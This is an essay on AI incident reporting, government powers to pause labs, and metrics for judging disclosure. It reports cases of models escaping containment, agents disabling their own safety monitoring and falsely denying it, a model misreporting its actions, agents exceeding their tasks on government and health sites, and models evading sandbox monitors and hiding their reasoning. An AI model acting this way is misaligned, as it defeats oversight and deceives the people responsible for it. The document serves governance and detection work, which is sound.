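Some of the labs' own leaders have argued for government-backed auditors. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September, warns that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who both signed in a personal capacity. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) also names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

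InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) reports on a paper that proposes placing auditors inside the leading labs and requiring the labs to report a few key measurements. These include how much research AI does, how fast models improve and how far labs rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. Governments would also monitor the riskiest experiments and be able to stop them. The paper accepts that hardware shortages or diminishing returns from research could prevent AI development from accelerating.

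Periodic reports may not be enough, because the way a lab works can change quickly between them. Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. An official who relied on a description of the lab from March would have known little about how it worked by August, while an auditor working inside the lab would have seen the change as it happened.

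### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work several times since the Hugging Face breach. It first suspended research tasks in which models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons were the breach and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

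OpenAI required each task to move to a more secure environment before it could restart, and staff assessed tasks one at a time. For the largest run, the company wanted results from smaller training runs that showed how the model behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether the model was aligned.

OpenAI paused training again in late September. On the 25th it disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions during the summer, and hours later it announced that it had stopped training its latest models. In one case, agents found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). But OpenAI's incident report links the pause to a different event, the escape of a research model from a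 restricted training environment on 20 September. The kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, and a lab that can't reliably stop a model has good reason to delay its next training run.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is much vaguer than the ones it gave in August, and it lets the company decide when it is confident enough.

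On 28 September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its task without permission and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

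These decisions are good evidence that a lab will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety without a legal order. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), Altman said the next day that OpenAI's approach included "sometimes not training a model", and that the company needed to make confident safety cases. But OpenAI chose the scope of each pause and the evidence that would end it. President Trump said the same day that his government would not limit AI's development.

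After the escape of 20 September, a government could also have required OpenAI to pass a test before restarting. OpenAI would have had to show an outside examiner that the shutdown control worked on a running model and that the rebuilt environment withstood a new attack. The examiner would have published the result without the technical details.

An official could also have asked why the newer Astra was more deceptive than the older one. If a change in training caused this, other labs might be about to make the same change. None of the state laws would have required OpenAI to explain, because the deception appeared in tests and harmed nobody. Even if a model isn't released, the lab can use it internally, so a government would need to set conditions for internal use too.

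A government can protect a careful lab from competitors that don't pause. If several labs' models have the same fault, ordering all the labs to pause delays them all but gives none of them an advantage. An order also avoids the antitrust risk of labs agreeing among themselves to pause.

### The power to stop

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create a senior official for AI security in the Commerce Department, who could license independent organisations to assess labs, including how labs respond to the risks they find. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. A separate bill, the AI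 Kill Switch Act, would require labs to maintain ways to shut down their systems.

The licensed assessors could do much of the routine checking of repairs. The power to suspend is for extreme cases, and the Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified. A narrower power would therefore also help, allowing officials to stop one kind of test at one lab until the lab had repaired the fault.

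*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. The details of such limits matter, and Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. To get a court order under the bill, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent risk, explain how and when it could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. The bill would also stop states from requiring labs to report incidents.

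These safeguards exist because an official who could halt a lab at will might punish a company the government disliked, and a mistaken order could cost a lab hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, the draft appears to demand too much certainty. Suppose a two-week pause costs $200m and an accident would cost $10bn. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the accident by more than 2 percentage points ($200m ÷ $10bn). A judge who required the accident to be more likely than not could refuse a pause worth up to $5bn, or 25 times its cost.

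Forty-five days is also short. If a court had stopped OpenAI's hacking tests on 21 July, when the company admitted responsibility for the breach, the order would have expired on 4 September. METR's report appeared on 26 August, which would have left nine days to correct whatever it found.

A fairer system would require the government to justify stopping development and the lab to justify resuming it. The government could order a short emergency stop if it had good evidence of danger, and a court would review the order within days. The lab would then have to show an independent examiner that it had corrected the fault. It could appeal if the examiner delayed or demanded something unrelated to the incident.

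### Would stopping powers deter reports?

A lab that expects a report to halt its training has another reason to stay silent. In the running example, reporting costs a lab with full legal protection $16m. If one report in four leads to a stop that costs the lab $120m, the average cost of reporting rises by $30m to $46m. For reporting to be worthwhile, the loss from being caught would then have to be at least (46 − 5) ÷ 0.3, or about $137m, up from about $37m.

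Regulators can also impose a stop on a lab that conceals a finding, and this stop can reasonably last longer because the examiner has less reason to trust what the lab says about its repair. If a lab caught hiding a finding always faced a stop that cost $200m, silence would cost it 0.3 × 200 = $60m on average. Reporting would then be cheaper even without a fine, since 5 + 60 is more than 46. The calculation also exaggerates the deterrent somewhat, because a careful lab would often have paused anyway.

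Most reports should go to a body that cannot order a lab to stop development. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, and warns that a system that mixes these up may do each badly. A government can follow this advice by keeping two channels. The clearing house would receive reports of near misses, training faults and minor incidents, protect them with a safe harbour and pass on the lessons. A separate enforcement office would receive the serious incidents that the law requires labs to report, and only this office could order a stop.

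The channels have to join in a few cases, and the law should list them so that a lab knows before it reports:

1. The danger is continuing or likely to recur soon, and could seriously harm people outside the lab.
2. The lab misses the deadline in its correction plan, or resumes the work without passing the agreed test.
3. The lab has falsified its report or destroyed evidence.

In the first two cases, the clearing house would give the enforcement office only what it needs to stop the danger, and the office could not use that information to fine the lab for the original incident. A lab that reported honestly might lose two weeks of training but would keep its legal protection. In the third case, it would lose that protection as well. NASA's aviation reporting system makes a similar exception for accidents and crimes.

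The clearing house can also send general lessons to the enforcement office without naming the labs that reported them. If four labs separately report that agents have escaped the same kind of sandbox, the office can require every lab to test for that weakness, and none of the four faces an investigation for reporting it.

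## Judging whether the arrangement works

After a year or so, officials will want to know whether these two channels have made accidents less likely. They can't measure this directly, because severe accidents are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence. They can easily count reports, but the number may rise because models have become more dangerous or because labs have become more candid, and it may fall because models are safer or because labs are disclosing less. In Denmark, for instance, aviation reports rose after the law changed, probably because people stopped hiding events.

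### Why the number of reports misleads

The count of incidents depends heavily on which labs publish them. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 that an AI agent found by searching public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR left out incidents without enough detail, so Anthropic probably has more on the list because it describes more of its incidents in detail. The list isn't good evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other labs' models never do.

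The count also depends on how hard a lab looks. Anthropic's tally of intrusions rose from three to four in August 2026, although no model had done anything new. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found transcripts of the fourth intrusion, which they had previously missed, while assembling material for METR. In the wider search that followed, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them.

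Planted examples of bad behaviour make it possible to correct incident counts for changes in detection. Suppose a lab reports 10 incidents one year and 20 the next, while the share of planted examples it catches rises from 25% to 80%. The real number of incidents probably fell from about 40 to about 25, even though reports doubled.

A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. Nine incidents in 43,000 runs would mean something very different. Testers can compare the 21% rate with the next model's.

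### Five better measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share first found by outsiders | Incidents that outsiders found before the lab did, divided by all known incidents | It falls if outsiders stop looking |
| Time from event to notice | Median days from the event to its discovery, and from discovery to telling the victim or government | Incidents that nobody has found yet are missing, so delays look too short |
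| Ratio of near misses to harms | Reported near misses divided by reported incidents that caused harm | Labs can add trivial near misses |
| Share of lessons adopted | Labs that had the fault and repaired it, divided by labs that had it | Labs may claim repairs that don't work |
| Repeats of a known failure | Incidents whose cause appeared in an earlier warning, divided by all incidents | Vague warnings make repeats hard to recognise |

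Nobody knows what ratio of near misses to harms AI labs should report, but differences between labs can be a sign of under-reporting. If one lab reports 40 near misses and two harms, and a similar lab reports one near miss and two harms, the second lab is probably overlooking near misses or withholding them.

Only labs that had the fault should count towards the share of lessons adopted. If a warning goes to five labs, one of them doesn't use the affected method, and three of the other four make a fix that passes a test, the share is 75%.

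Repeated failures are harder to judge. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular, the contractor whose tests had let Anthropic's models reach the internet, had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August 2026, five days after Anthropic's announcement. If OpenAI's tests ran before that announcement, the announcement may have helped to reveal an existing fault, but if they ran afterwards, the failure was a repeat. Anyone judging the arrangement therefore needs to know when a failure happened as well as when it was disclosed.

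AISI's own incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Obsolete asks why AISI was still testing models with hacking tools and internet access without better real-time monitoring. The technical cause was different, because AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, as it usually did. The incident counts as a repeat only if the lesson of the breach was to monitor any hacking test that can reach real systems. Ending each warning with a specific check to carry out would avoid such disputes.

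AISI did well on speed, publishing a 35-page technical report within a week of discovering that something was wrong. It also no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

### Estimating what goes unreported

None of these measures directly shows how many incidents stay hidden. An evaluator can estimate the number by checking how many incidents appear on both of two lists, one from labs and one from outsiders. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

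Suppose labs report 20 incidents, outsiders find 15, and six appear in both lists. Labs therefore reported six of the 15 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported all incidents at the same rate, the total is:

20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

The two lists contain 29 different incidents between them (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 appear in neither. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Four matches instead of six would give a total of 75, and eight would give about 38.

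The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in one list is no more or less likely than any other to be in the other. This is often false, because both labs and outsiders tend to notice conspicuous incidents. Suppose there were really 100 incidents, of which 30 visibly affected outside systems and 70 stayed almost entirely inside labs:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
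|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Reported by labs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Found by outsiders | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| In both lists | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 50, but the labs reported only 20% of incidents. Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately would help. The estimate for conspicuous incidents is 15 × 12 ÷ 6 = 30, which is correct. The quiet ones can't be estimated because the lists have none in common, but the evaluator can at least take this as a warning that outsiders can't see them.

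The estimate can also be too high. If outsiders concentrate on incidents that labs leave out, fewer of the incidents they find will match those the labs report. With only three matches, the estimate would be 100, even if the true total were 50.

For AI labs, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high. News coverage of an incident can push a lab to confirm it, and a lab's announcement leads outsiders to add the incident to their lists. Both reactions create matches even when one side would not have found the incident on its own. An evaluator should therefore record who found each incident first, and treat 50 as a minimum unless there is evidence that outsiders avoid incidents that labs report.

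Matching also takes judgement. The OECD's incident monitor entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an AI-written summary that combines complaints from several developers. If OpenAI reported each deletion separately, the evaluator would have to decide whether the entry counted as one match or several. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 recorded AI incidents with what the companies told investors, using the filing in force on the date of each incident and the next periodic one. Officials could check labs' quarterly summaries against outside lists in the same way.

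The best second list would come from auditors who read a random sample of a lab's transcripts. If they found 15 incidents and the lab had reported six of them, the estimate that the lab reports 40% of incidents would hold even if it preferred to report certain kinds. But if one transcript in 100,000 contains an incident, auditors would need to examine about 1.5 million to find 15. They would have to rely on AI for most of the reading, and would miss any incidents the AI missed.

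### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. The total is probably at least 21, but the dates and how each case came to light are more informative.

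In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, two to four months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". To choose a remedy, an evaluator would need to know when OpenAI noticed the breach. If it noticed in June, it took far too long to tell the government, and a reporting deadline with a penalty might have helped. If it noticed in September, the weakness was in its searches, as with Anthropic's false police tip, and a deadline that started at discovery would have changed little.

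Outsiders made another case public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

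OpenAI may have known about the wiki before the researchers published. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. If the employees are right, OpenAI detected the incident and then concealed it. An evaluator should therefore record who found an incident first separately from who published it first, because better monitoring can help a lab find incidents sooner but can't stop it from concealing them.

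OpenAI has also published findings that no victim had already made public. The Foretellix CTO Blog describes OpenAI's 20 July report on a model that misbehaved during internal use as unusually candid. OpenAI's record of disclosure is mixed, and the available dates suggest it has been slow.

OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies still decide how, when and what to report. If each lab writes its own rules, an evaluator can check whether a lab follows them but can't fairly compare labs.

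### What an outside reader can verify

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from misaligned models is low. It lists several limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The public can check whether the argument makes sense, but can't see what Anthropic removed from the published version.

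METR's reviewers, who could read the internal version, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

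This review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing.

For a second review, published in November, METR received extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that automates research, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the early warning threshold for that risk.

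The same differences in access matter for incident reports:

| Can a reviewer tell whether... | Public report only | Internal report | Records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| the conclusions follow from the stated evidence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the public version leaves out bad news? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the stated facts are accurate? | No | No | Mostly |
| the lab has missed an incident? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

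An evaluator should state the level of access each figure is based on. A report of no incidents this quarter is much stronger evidence if the auditor searched the lab's records than if they only read its summary.

### When detection itself gets worse

All these measures become less reliable if monitors catch less misbehaviour over time, and there are signs that this is happening. In May 2026 AISI warned that AI systems could become harder to oversee, and it has since tracked the properties that make misbehaviour detectable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

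One such property is that models write down their reasoning, which the AI agents monitoring them typically read, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

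AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. The results show that a monitor that worked on last year's models may miss more of what newer ones do, but they don't show how often models try to escape in ordinary use.

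Asking models about their own behaviour is not a reliable check. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

Suppose a lab has 20 control incidents every year, and its monitor catches 90% of them in the first year and 50% in the second. Reports fall from 18 to 10, so the lab looks much safer even though it has just as many incidents. The two-list estimate won't reveal the problem if auditors use a similar monitor, because both lists will miss the same incidents. Planted examples can reveal it only if auditors create new ones with the latest models. Examples from older models would be too easy to catch and would make the monitor look better than it is. Auditors should also check network logs and victims' complaints, which don't depend on what a model writes.

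### Comparing countries

An evaluator may also want to know how a country's system compares with others. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions and published in November, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. One of these covers incident reporting and the sharing of near misses, and asks six questions:

1. Does an official channel for reporting AI incidents exist?
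2. Does the law or a formal rule require reports?
3. Do the rules explicitly cover near misses or similar warning signs?
4. Do formal arrangements exist for passing the information to other institutions or the public?
5. Have officials published records since 2024 of handling specific incidents?
6. Have officials responded to incidents in the country that public databases list?

The tiers run from S, the highest, through A to D. A country reaches tier A if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 5 are yes. Tier S also requires a yes to question 4 and to either question 3 or question 6. Only six of the 24 countries reached tier A or S, which the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen had such arrangements for monitoring risks, and seven for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

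A country can reach even the highest tier without covering near misses, so the six countries do not necessarily collect them. The criteria are also a weak measure of how well a system works. For example, one published case since 2024 is enough to fully satisfy question 5. State laws can count towards a country's result, so California's reporting duty can improve the American score even though it did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

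The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026, and according to the report, failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that none exists. The assessment is useful for finding countries that have no channel or duty at all. To judge an existing system, an evaluator needs the five measures and the estimate of unreported incidents.

### Signs of failure and what to change

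| Sign | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find a growing share of incidents first | The lab searches too little | Require more frequent searches and test the monitor with planted examples |
| Outsiders publish incidents that lab staff already knew about | Managers conceal findings | Raise the penalty for concealment and protect every employee who reports |
| Victims hear months after the lab noticed | The deadline has no force | Make the fine grow with each week of delay |
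| Labs report harms but almost no near misses | Staff fear punishment or don't recognise near misses | Widen the safe harbour and give labs examples |
| Officials can't keep up with minor reports | The threshold for immediate reports is too low | Move minor events to quarterly summaries |
| Labs receive warnings but change nothing | The warnings are too vague, or nobody follows them up | Add a test to each warning and collect the results |
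| A failure returns after a lab has repaired it | The repair missed the cause | Require an outside test before work resumes |
| Reports fall and monitors catch fewer planted examples | Detection is getting worse | Limit what new models can reach until monitoring improves |

If several signs appear together, officials should usually fix detection first, because most of the other fixes depend on it. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, which would let victims report incidents that a lab's own monitors miss.

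Officials should decide in advance which results will trigger a correction, so that a lab can't argue about the standard after seeing its score. For example, a lab might have to search twice as often if outsiders found more than 25% of its incidents before it did, two quarters in a row. But if there are only four incidents in a quarter, one outside discovery changes the share by 25 percentage points. When the numbers are this small, officials should look into each case before they change the rules.
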